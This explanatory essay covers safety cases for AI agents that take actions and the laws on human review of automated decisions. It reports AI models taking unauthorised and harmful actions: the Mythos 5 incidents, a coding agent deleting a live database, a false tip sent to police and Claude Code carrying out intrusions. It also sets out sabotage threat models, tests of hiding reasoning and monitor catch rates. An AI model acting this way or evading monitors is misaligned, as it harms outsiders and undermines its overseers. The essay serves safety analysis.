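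In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was a simulation. They were correct, so these figures may not reflect how they would treat real systems.

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents as this evidence came in. In July, according to The Decoder, it treated them as operational errors and suggested that a prompt specifying which systems were off limits might have prevented them. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had reasoned with a bias towards continuing. In a hazard analysis, the open connection and the models' behaviour are both causes of the same hazard, and removing either might have prevented the harm. Anthropic believes that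 isolating the tests as intended would have prevented it.

That remedy isn't available when the task needs a connection. In one of its own evaluations, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions even though no one had misconfigured anything. When an agent needs access to do its job, what it does with that access depends on its training, its instructions and whatever limits other software enforces.

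### How developers, deployers and users would draw the line

A developer such as Anthropic has a practical reason to draw the boundary by ownership, because it usually can't see which accounts its customers connect to a model. It also has a commercial reason, because a narrow boundary leaves other companies responsible for most of the harmful states. In its advice on using Claude in the Chrome browser, Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts, which leaves the user to limit what the agent can reach.

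The same advice also restricts actions based on their effect, prohibiting Claude from trading stocks or entering sensitive data, whoever owns the account. A developer can impose such limits without knowing anything about the customer, because it controls the model's training and some of the software around it. When the model works inside a known organisation, a developer may instead start by considering what the model can access. In one of its risk reports, Anthropic considers a model with powerful access within an organisation that could use it to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions.

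Responsibility for permissions fits the deployer best, because the deployer connects the model to its tools and supplies the credentials. In practice, several companies may share that role. Cursor had connected Claude to tools for writing and running code, and PocketOS had put the resulting agent to work in its own business. The AI Incident Database lists Crane as the deployer, although Crane had not designed the agent. A list of responsible parties limited to the developer, the deployer and the user would omit Railway, whose decisions about tokens and backups did as much as anyone's to make the deletion possible.

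Crane mainly blames Cursor's agent, Railway's service and an industry that promotes AI safety faster than it delivers it. Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to the decision to give an agent access to the live system. These explanations are compatible, since the deletion required both a service that obeyed the command at once and a customer whose agent could send it. Crane wants safer products, while the foundation's explanation suggests giving agents less access. Who should pay for such a loss is a separate legal question.

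Most users would probably draw the line around the task they set and the things they own. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder would see a deleted photograph in that folder as the agent's doing, but might never think about the agent's effect on a stranger's website. Users are also badly placed to draw the line around what the agent has permission to do, because they may not know what that includes. A browser may be logged in to dozens of services, and even PocketOS, a software company, did not know what one of its own tokens allowed.

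People outside all three roles have the most reason to prefer a boundary based on effect. The Philadelphia police had no contract with Anthropic and no say in the test. In a statement quoted by Fortune, they asked technology companies to prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement, regardless of the model's instructions or who ran the test. To someone whose records an agent has changed, the agent's credentials matter only because they help explain how the change happened.

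Because the parties prefer different boundaries, each can leave the same hazard to somebody else. A developer may expect the deployer to limit the credentials, the deployer may expect the hosting company to confirm deletions, and the hosting company may assume that anyone with a valid token intends the requests they send. Anthropic and its testing partner had much the same problem over whether the test was offline. Before connecting an agent to a service, the parties could list each harmful state and the organisation that will prevent it. They would then see which states nobody had agreed to prevent before anything went wrong.

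### How often this happens

These cases came to light because a company or a victim chose to publish them, so they don't show how common such events are. Anthropic has published the results of a search of about 481 million transcripts of its tests, training and other internal work for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the search flagged. The review found the four cybersecurity incidents again and no others as severe.

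It would be a mistake to turn this into an accident rate. The four incidents involved seven runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of them. Treating each transcript as one run gives about 1 in 69 million. But Anthropic's earlier search covered only the 141,000 or so cybersecurity transcripts in which it believed a model could have obtained internet access, and it found six of the seven runs:

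- 7 out of 481,000,000 ≈ 1 in 69 million
- 6 out of 141,000 ≈ 1 in 23,500

The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, mainly because a model had little opportunity to harm an outsider in most of the larger set. The rate among tests that had an accidental connection would be higher than both.

The count has other limits. It covers one company's internal records, so it could not have included an accident at a customer such as PocketOS. The earlier search missed a batch of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, and the later search used a model as the reviewer. The high threshold also excludes events that Anthropic considers much less severe, such as the false tip. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to the transcripts and to its staff for an independent investigation, which may improve on the count.

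## What a safety case must show about a system that acts

Engineers build a safety case around one main statement, called the top-level claim. For an advisory system, a suitable claim is that its outputs do not materially increase the harm people do. For an acting system, the claim is that the system will not enter specified states. In the payment example, one such state is that the company's money has gone to an unverified account.

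Evidence that a system won't help people do harm may not show that it won't do harm through its own actions, and vice versa. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database did not make anyone more able to do harm, because anybody with the same token could have sent the same command. A safety case that covered only advice could therefore have been correct and still have missed the deletion. Similarly, showing that a chatbot has no tools would rule out its deleting a database, but it might still teach somebody to make a poison.

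### The evidence for each claim

| | Advisory system | Acting system |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level claim | Its outputs do not materially increase the harm people do | It will not enter the specified states |
| What analysts compare | What people can do with the system and without it | What the system does and the list of states |
| Typical evidence | Trials with and without the system; tests of expert knowledge; tests of how well it refuses dangerous requests | A hazard analysis; tests of the limits on its commands; tests of which commands the model attempts; monitoring records |
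| What would refute the claim | People do much more harm with the system | The system enters one of the states |

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) includes the kind of trial the advice claim needs. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group, which could use the internet but not Anthropic's models, scored 25%. People who had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%. That was 2.53 times the control group's score, below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as the threshold for its stronger protections. But the 63% had a margin of 13 percentage points either way, and the top of that range, 76%, would have been about three times the control group's score, above the threshold. Anthropic applied the stronger protections to Opus 4 anyway, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them.

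Someone with a good plan is still far from having a weapon, and every participant who used Opus 4 made critical errors. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how skilled a real attacker would be, or how much success depends on practical skill that can't be learned from text.

The result also depends on which other models people could use. Anthropic estimates both the risk its models add beyond the risk from other developers' models and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. If a rival's chatbot gives equally dangerous advice, the first estimate will be low, but the second may still be high.

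A claim that a system never enters a hazardous state doesn't depend on how other systems behave. A payment to a thief is a hazard even if a rival's agent would have made the same payment. But this claim is harder to support than a comparison, because a single wrong payment refutes it. Most real systems fail occasionally, so engineers usually have to set a limit on how often the system may enter each hazardous state and show that it will stay within that limit.

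### Anthropic's reports on sabotage

Anthropic has published several arguments about what its models will not do. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties they might later have under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Until then, the policy had mainly addressed people who misuse models.

In the full report, Anthropic (2025) limits its scope to "threats caused largely by model actions" and leaves out those in which people's harmful intentions play a central role. It concludes that there is a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 acting by itself in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Three claims support this conclusion:

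- Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of work without help.
- It cannot reliably hide what it is doing during such tasks. In one test, researchers gave it an ordinary task and a secret harmful one. When it reasoned in writing, it could not avoid mentioning the harmful task.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next, though it may still do something clearly wrong in rare cases.

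The report then applies this evidence to nine ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as hiding a weakness in code or corrupting the training data of a later model. Anthropic finds the evidence strongly reassuring about plans that require a model to work carefully for a long time without being detected, but less reassuring about harm from a single action.

This argument counts unreliability in the model's favour. Anthropic notes, for example, that Opus 4 tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. A model that makes such mistakes would probably be bad at sabotage, but a company could not safely let it pay suppliers. The same mistakes can therefore be evidence that a model will not deliberately cause a catastrophe and that it will accidentally cause smaller losses.

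Anthropic's 2026 reports still separate harm by people from harm by models, although the boundary has shifted. A February report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6 repeats the pilot's scope almost word for word. The Risk Report from the same month has separate sections for sabotage, where the concern is AI "autonomously causing harm", and for chemical and biological weapons, where the concern is how much a model helps people. Another section covers automated research, which Anthropic considers dangerous both when people control it and when a model with harmful goals does.

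The treatment of mistakes has changed more. In February, Anthropic included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the causes of sabotage. By April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, excluded both "honest mistakes" and intentional misuse. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August keeps misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that developers did not intend, as a separate threat, and argues separately that the risk of somebody deliberately building harmful behaviour into a model is low. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the August report also leaves out honest mistakes. The objection matters for agents in ordinary use because the calendar agent's email and perhaps the PocketOS deletion were mistakes of this kind.

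The evidence has had to change as models have improved. Opus 4's weakness at long tasks supported the pilot report, but Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as far more capable and notes that it has the opportunity to do most of what the report considers. The April report therefore estimates two things separately:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Tests of the model's behaviour bear mostly on the first factor, while monitoring and security bear on the second. A developer who can no longer argue that a model is incapable of sabotage needs stronger evidence for at least one of the two factors.

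METR (2026), an outside reviewer, agreed with the conclusion about Opus 4.6 but considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR was also more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A developer cannot have that evidence before release, when a safety case matters most.

As thezvi notes, the August Risk Report raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gave the same rating in September. The system card also concludes that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The advice claim for Fable, the generally available version, now depends on safeguards that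 block such help.

### When a person supplies the intent

Some harm involves both a person's intentions and a model's actions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group backed by the Chinese state used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded.

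People chose the targets and approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen passwords to reach further systems, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates from the pace and pattern of requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic can see only what passes through Claude, so it may have missed work that people did elsewhere.

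Claude advised at the steps that waited for an operator's approval and acted at most of the others. In one database theft, for example, it created a hidden account for later access before the operator reviewed its findings. Anthropic likewise states that Claude performed the intrusions "rather than merely advising on techniques".

People's intentions were central to the campaign, so it falls outside the pilot report on sabotage. It also falls outside the weapons sections of the February Risk Report, which cover only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has a threat intelligence team that investigates cyberattacks, and the Risk Reports focus on a few dangers that Anthropic considers potentially catastrophic. thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but finds it odd to leave them out.

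Testing the advice claim here would mean comparing the campaign with what the same group could have done without Claude. The group had plenty of resources and mostly used standard, freely available tools, so it might have hired more hackers instead. Claude also reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. But at its peak Claude made several requests per second, which no human team could match. Claude probably increased the harm, but without a comparison group nobody can say by how much.

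The action claim is easier to judge. A coding agent should never have control of a computer whose owner has not agreed to it. Claude Code gained such control, and the hazard would have been the same if its operators had been honest testers who typed the wrong address. The operators' intentions matter for assigning blame, but they are not part of the hazard. An analyst using STPA considers the worst-case environment, which includes a user who lies.

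The operators falsely claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Software that checked one command at a time might have allowed nearly all of them. A safety case for this agent would therefore need evidence that the developer can recognise an attack from many requests together, before a break-in succeeds. The campaign's sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but too late for some victims.

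A developer can also check who its users are. Anthropic now gives only vetted people and organisations direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which has more permissive cybersecurity safeguards. Vetting reduces the number of users with bad intentions, but it does little to stop an honest user's agent from attacking the wrong company. The safety case therefore still needs limits on the agent's commands.

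### How rare failures add up

Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of failing each time it acts, and that its failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The probability that a single action goes well is 1 − *p*, and the probability that all of *N* actions go well is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The probability of at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

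If an agent fails in 1 of every 10,000 actions, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 100 actions, nearly 10% over 1,000 and 63% over 10,000. An agent that seems almost perfect to one user can fail at least once on most days if a company uses it heavily.

Nobody knows the true failure rate in advance, so testers have to estimate it. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test actions without a failure. To find how high the failure rate could plausibly be, a statistician looks for the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

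(1 − *p*)^3,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 1 in 1,000

The test puts the 95% upper bound on the agent's failure rate at 1 in 1,000 actions. At that rate, an agent taking 10,000 actions a day would fail about 10 times a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot rule out a rate this high.

Tighter bounds require many more trials. To show with the same confidence that the agent fails no more than once a day on average, the testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. To show that it fails no more than once a year, they would need about 11 million. The same arithmetic applies to an advisory system that answers 10,000 questions a day, but a user may stop some of the bad answers from doing harm.

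Repetition can also help the people watching an agent. In its February report, Anthropic explains that for over 90% of its employees, another model reviews at least 10% of the code changes and terminal commands that Claude Code produces. In a pilot test with synthetic attacks, this monitor caught 91% of them. If it reviews 10% of actions and catches 91% of the harmful ones it reviews, it has about a 9% chance of catching any particular harmful action. For a plan that needs 30 separate harmful actions, its chance of catching at least one is:

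1 − (1 − 0.091)^30 ≈ 94%

This figure is rough because the monitor also looks back at earlier actions in a session, which improves its coverage, while a second filter that Anthropic did not test in the same way may discard some real alarms. Still, the calculation helps explain why evidence from monitoring is more reassuring about long plans than about single actions. The monitoring also happens after the agent acts, so it could reveal that an agent had deleted a database but could not prevent the deletion.

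All of these calculations assume that failures are independent, which is often untrue for AI agents. Copies of the same model share weaknesses, so a web page that misleads one copy may mislead thousands. Failures also cluster in particular settings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) of one evaluation. The four incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) all came from one partner's tests, which shared a setup fault.

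When failures cluster, the worst day can be much worse even if the average failure rate is unchanged. Consider two agents that each take 10,000 actions a day and average one failure a day. The first agent's failures are independent, so it has at least one on 63% of days and rarely more than four. The second has no failures for 99 days and then 100 on the next, perhaps after a faulty software update. A company that could recover from one wrong payment a day might not survive a hundred in one day.

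Clustering also makes tests less informative. Suppose the 3,000 trials were 30 situations, each worded in 100 ways, and the agent either handles every wording of a situation or fails on all of them. The testers then have only 30 independent results, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 10%.

An attacker raises the risk of failure by looking for inputs that cause it. Doshi and colleagues point out that a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once. A failure rate measured on ordinary work is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will behave under attack.

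The most serious losses may have no usable failure rate. Carlucci and colleagues considered estimating the probability that a company loses control of its AI systems, but decided against it. They found no established way to break such an event into steps with measurable probabilities, no past catastrophe to learn from, and no mature tests of how likely models are to attempt one. They used STPA and related methods instead, because these can identify conditions to prevent without assigning each one a probability.

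### From losses to enforced limits

Developers can prevent a dangerous command from taking effect instead of showing that a model rarely issues one. Doshi and colleagues use their calendar agent to show how designers can start with a list of losses and derive limits that software enforces.

The two losses described earlier, a leak of private information and late notice of a change, each lead to a requirement. Emails about an event must contain only essential details unless the user has authorised more, and the agent must promptly tell all other attendees when an event changes.

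A model could still misjudge which details are "essential", so Doshi and colleagues turn each requirement into a specification that a program can check:

- All details of an event are private to people who are not attending it. Anything derived from those details is at least as private, and an email must not contain anything that is private to its recipient.
- After each change to an event, the agent's next step must be to send one email to every attendee.

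The user's colleagues are attending the work meeting but not the medical appointment. Under the first specification, the agent can tell them the meeting's new time but cannot mention the treatment. It also cannot write that the user has "a health matter", because that phrase is derived from the private appointment. The user can override these restrictions by explicitly confirming that the agent may share a detail.

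The software that enforces these specifications from outside the model needs information on which data are private and what each tool can do. Doshi and colleagues therefore propose an extension to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. Each tool would have to label its capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and how far its output can be trusted. The software could then block private data from reaching any tool that sends information outside, and prompt the user when a label is uncertain.

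These labels are difficult to apply to a language model because, once the model has read the whole calendar, any sentence it writes might be derived from a private entry. The most cautious policy is to forbid all emails after the agent has read the calendar, but then the agent could no longer tell people about changes. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes an email. Designers who accept more risk could allow emails that follow an approved template.

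They checked the design using Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. The check found no leaks once the rules were in place, and the agent could still move events and notify people. This is useful because a rule that restricts emails could easily have conflicted with one that requires them.

The check did not test a working agent. Doshi and colleagues leave building the software that would intercept real commands to future work. The result also doesn't cover sequences longer than the limit, or a tool whose maker has labelled private data as public.

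It also does not cover hazards that nobody wrote down. The agent could cancel an important meeting and promptly email everyone about it, or send an email with the wrong time, without breaking either specification. A safety case for the calendar agent would need further rules for these hazards, and evidence that the labels are accurate and that no command can bypass the software.

### One case for the model and one for each deployment

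Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with one job. They argue that general-purpose agents are hard to secure because designers struggle to state precise safety requirements for such a wide scope. A list of forbidden states for a calendar is fairly short, but an agent with a web browser and a terminal could do almost anything a person can do with a computer.

One option is to divide the safety case between the developer and the deployers. The developer writes a case for the model, covering what it can do, what it tends to attempt and how it responds to attacks. Each deployer then writes a case for its own use of the model, listing the states that must not occur and the limits that prevent them.

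*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety depends on how a model interacts with its tools, its data and the software that coordinates them, which is a reason for separate deployment cases. Testing the model alone therefore misses some risks, and finding them requires testing the model again inside each workflow that uses it.

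Whether a failure rate is acceptable also depends on how many invoices the system handles. Suppose a developer shows that its model tries to pay an unverified account no more than once in 1,000 invoices. For the company with 10,000 invoices a year, that means at most about 10 attempts a year. If the payment hold stops 80% of them, up to about 2 wrong payments get through. A payment firm that handles 10,000 invoices a day could have 10 attempts and 2 wrong payments every day. The evidence about the model is the same for both, but the result might be acceptable only to the smaller company.

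The two cases have to fit together because a developer's evidence holds only under certain conditions, which the developer has to state and the deployer has to meet. Anthropic lists such conditions for its February argument about sabotage. One is that many people can observe the model's behaviour, and Anthropic would reconsider the argument if a new model worked in a relevant setting where fewer than 25 technical staff could observe it. A new model can also invalidate a deployer's case. Carlucci and colleagues' analysis includes a safety constraint that safeguards must match the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times, which a deployer can't ensure if the developer replaces the model without notice.

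Dividing the work does not fully answer Doshi and colleagues. If a deployer gives an agent a browser, a terminal and every password in the office, the deployment is as hard to specify as the model. PocketOS could not have written an accurate safety case for its coding agent, because it did not know what one of its own tokens allowed. Small companies may also lack the staff to write one.

A deployer can rule out some harmful actions without specifying everything an agent should do. A software company could let a coding agent work freely on a test copy, give it no credentials for the live database and keep backups that the agent cannot reach. Its safety case could then support the claim that the agent will not destroy the live data, without showing that the agent writes good code. This claim is narrower than "the agent is safe", but the company can check it by testing the agent's credentials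 and restoring a backup.

Dividing the case this way therefore seems better than using a single case for a general-purpose model, provided that each deployer restricts the agent's tools enough to know what the agent can reach. Where a deployer cannot do that and the possible losses are severe, Doshi and colleagues advise giving the agent very little autonomy or not using one.

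## Rules that depend on whether a person reviews the output

The writer of a safety case can choose how much to rely on a human reviewer, but for some software that choice has legal consequences. Medical software in the United States can avoid regulation as a medical device if doctors can check the basis of its advice. European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement.

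Each law needs a way to decide whether a person's involvement counts. Under a formal test, it counts if the person had the chance to refuse the output. Under a substantive test, the person must also have had real influence on the result. The office worker who sends two hundred drafts unread would meet the formal test but not the substantive one.

### Software that advises doctors

Software for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device under American law. In 2016, Congress made an exception for some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four statutory criteria, all of which the software must meet:

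- It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests on samples such as blood, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
- It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, about a patient or in general.
- It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
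- It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The fourth criterion makes the human intermediary part of the legal definition of a medical device. A program that recommends treatments for high blood pressure may not be a device if it identifies the guideline behind each recommendation, but it is one if it doesn't explain its recommendations.

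The FDA issued this guidance on 29 January 2026. It replaced a version from 6 January, which had replaced one from 2022. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version thought it imposed conditions that were arguably not in the statute. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA made the 6 January revision without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of that size. The guidance gives the FDA's current reading of the law and is not binding.

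On that reading, software meets the third criterion if it offers options, but not if it issues a directive. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other criteria. One example is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

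To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed the algorithm, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also flag missing, corrupted or unexpected input. Such a warning could help the pharmacist who approved a dose based on a misread weight, but only if the software flagged the weight as unexpected.

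The FDA does not accept that a professional can independently review advice on an urgent decision, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time. A program that predicts a patient's general risk of a heart attack or stroke can therefore be exempt from the device rules, while one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours cannot. The FDA also cites automation bias, which it expects to be worse when people must act quickly.

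Software that advises patients directly also remains a device, so an insulin calculator for patients is regulated however clearly it explains its doses.

The FDA's criteria require that the doctor have the information and time to disagree, not just be present. But they concern what the maker intends and what the design makes possible, so they do not require evidence that doctors in a particular hospital read the explanations.

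### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions about people in any field. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea behind it to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing when a decision involved assessing somebody's behaviour.

Article 22 applies only to a decision about a person that is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal or similarly significant effects on that person. One of the GDPR's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Most of the agent accidents described earlier would fall outside the rule. For instance, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database made no decision about a person.

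Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless one of three exceptions applies:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

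Rijo reports that Europe's data protection authorities, in guidelines from 2017, require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review" for a decision to fall outside Article 22. They rejected the literal reading of "solely", under which involving any person at all seems to be enough.

In the largest recent case, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator. The Dutch authority found that Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings with no human intervention, so the case did not depend on how carefully anyone reviewed the decisions. Uber disputes part of this, saying that it never automated permanent deactivations and that low ratings led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

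### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how it had arrived at her score, SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but would not reveal which details it used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

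SCHUFA's description is correct under the test used earlier to separate advising from acting, because a score changes nothing for the applicant until the bank acts on it.

The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, nevertheless ruled that calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. It reasoned that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, and that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The score also affected people significantly, because the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan to someone with a poor score. Article 22 therefore applies to the score when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

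The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank generally could not explain the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. In effect, the court drew the system boundary around both companies, while SCHUFA had wanted it drawn around only the calculation.

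The ruling depends heavily on the "almost all cases" finding, which the CJEU accepted from the German court without investigating it. According to an analysis in Verfassungsblog (2023), it is clearer that SCHUFA produces the score automatically than that the score is a decision. The CJEU also left it to the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring.

In a later case in February 2025, the CJEU ruled that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. According to Rijo, a company can no longer refuse to answer by citing a trade secret, but must submit that claim to the competent authority or court. An Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

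### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK version with new rules, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (using personal data to assess or predict something about a person).

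The definition is close to how EU regulators already read "solely", but the consequences are milder. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A company may let software make significant decisions if the company informs the people affected and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data. Public Law Project objected in evidence to Parliament that, for all other data, the change removes people's right not to have significant decisions made about them without meaningful human involvement.

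The same Act contains a purely formal test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision therefore does not count as entirely automated if an officer could step in, even if no officer ever does.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes its main finding, that many employers that automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions. Many had described their software as decision support, although often nobody was meaningfully involved in the decisions, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated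 Decision-Making Guidance*.

### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory work

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems as products, places extra requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. An annex lists the uses that count, and one of them is evaluating whether individuals are creditworthy. Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk and meets at least one of four conditions, which law firms including Cuatrecasas and Addleshaw Goddard have summarised:

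- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a task that prepares for an assessment relevant to one of the listed uses.

ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives examples of exempt tasks, such as sorting documents or finding the relevant regulations, in which the system does not assess the particular case. A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption.

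Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, a provider cannot qualify for this exemption simply by requiring a person to approve the output. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which a reviewer cannot change, though human involvement can help to show that a task is only procedural or preparatory. Human oversight is one of the duties that systems must meet once they are classified as high-risk.

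The draft also prevents a company from dividing a system into parts that each look harmless. If several components, including linked agents, together materially influence a decision about a person, the European Commission would assess them as one system.

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but an amending EU regulation postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July.

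### One lender, three versions of the software

Suppose a lender uses software to assess applicants for personal loans. The first version ranks them by how likely they are to repay, and a loan officer decides whom to accept. The second recommends accepting or refusing each applicant, and the officer confirms or changes the recommendation. The third rejects everyone below a cut-off score without involving the officer.

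The FDA's criteria do not cover loans, so the last row of the table describes equivalent medical software, which ranks treatments, recommends one or orders one by itself.

| Rule | Ranks | Recommends | Rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR | Outside the rule, unless the ranking largely settles who gets a loan | Outside the rule only if the officer's review is meaningful | Prohibited unless an exception applies |
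| UK rules | No safeguards required if the officer is meaningfully involved | No safeguards required if the officer is meaningfully involved | Allowed with safeguards; tighter limits for sensitive data |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| FDA criteria (medical equivalent) | Can fall outside device regulation | Device rules not enforced if only one option is clinically appropriate | A medical device |

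All three versions are high-risk under the AI Act because they have the same purpose. Even the ranking version cannot use the exemption, because predicting whether somebody will repay is profiling. A lawyer quoted in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* warns that the profiling rule "matters enormously" for credit decisions. A separate program that only sorted the applicants' documents into folders could qualify for the exemption. Under the draft guidelines, software that assessed only companies' finances could also avoid the high-risk class, because this listed use concerns individuals.

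The ranking version is hard to classify under Article 22 because the officer may review only some of the applications. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the lender has money for 200 loans. The officer reads the files in order of rank, turns down a few applicants and stops when the money runs out, perhaps at number 260. The officer has exercised real judgement about those 260 people. But nobody has opened the file of the applicant ranked 900th, whom the software has rejected just as the third version would have.

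The SCHUFA judgment suggests that this ranking could itself be a decision, because it plays a determining role for every applicant near the bottom. But that case involved a score that one company sold to another, and the CJEU was partly concerned that neither could be made to explain it, whereas a lender can explain a ranking it builds itself. A regulator could reach the same result more simply by finding that no person was meaningfully involved in refusing the applicants whose files nobody opened.

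How the law treats the recommending version depends on what the officer does. An officer who reads the file, has the authority to disagree and sometimes does is meaningfully involved under both the EU and UK rules. An officer who confirms every recommendation within seconds probably is not, so the law would treat the recommending version much like the third.

### The incentive to keep a nominal reviewer

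Suppose the third version rejects 18,000 applicants a year. A clerk who spent 20 seconds confirming each rejection would need 100 hours a year. Under a purely formal test, that review would be enough to free the lender from Article 22 altogether.

The applicants could then be worse off than with no clerk at all. An applicant rejected by software alone generally has a right to human review and to contest the result. If the clerk's click took the decision outside Article 22, the applicant would lose those rights and get only a 20-second review. A person who reviews a contested refusal is also likely to know more than the clerk, because the applicant can explain what the software got wrong.

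Under a substantive test, the clerk's click no longer helps the lender, but the lender has a reason to produce evidence that looks like review. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for hospitals, recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule an AI system, since a rate near zero may mean that they are approving its output without checking it. But if regulators relied on that rate alone, a lender could tell its officers to overturn a few recommendations at random.

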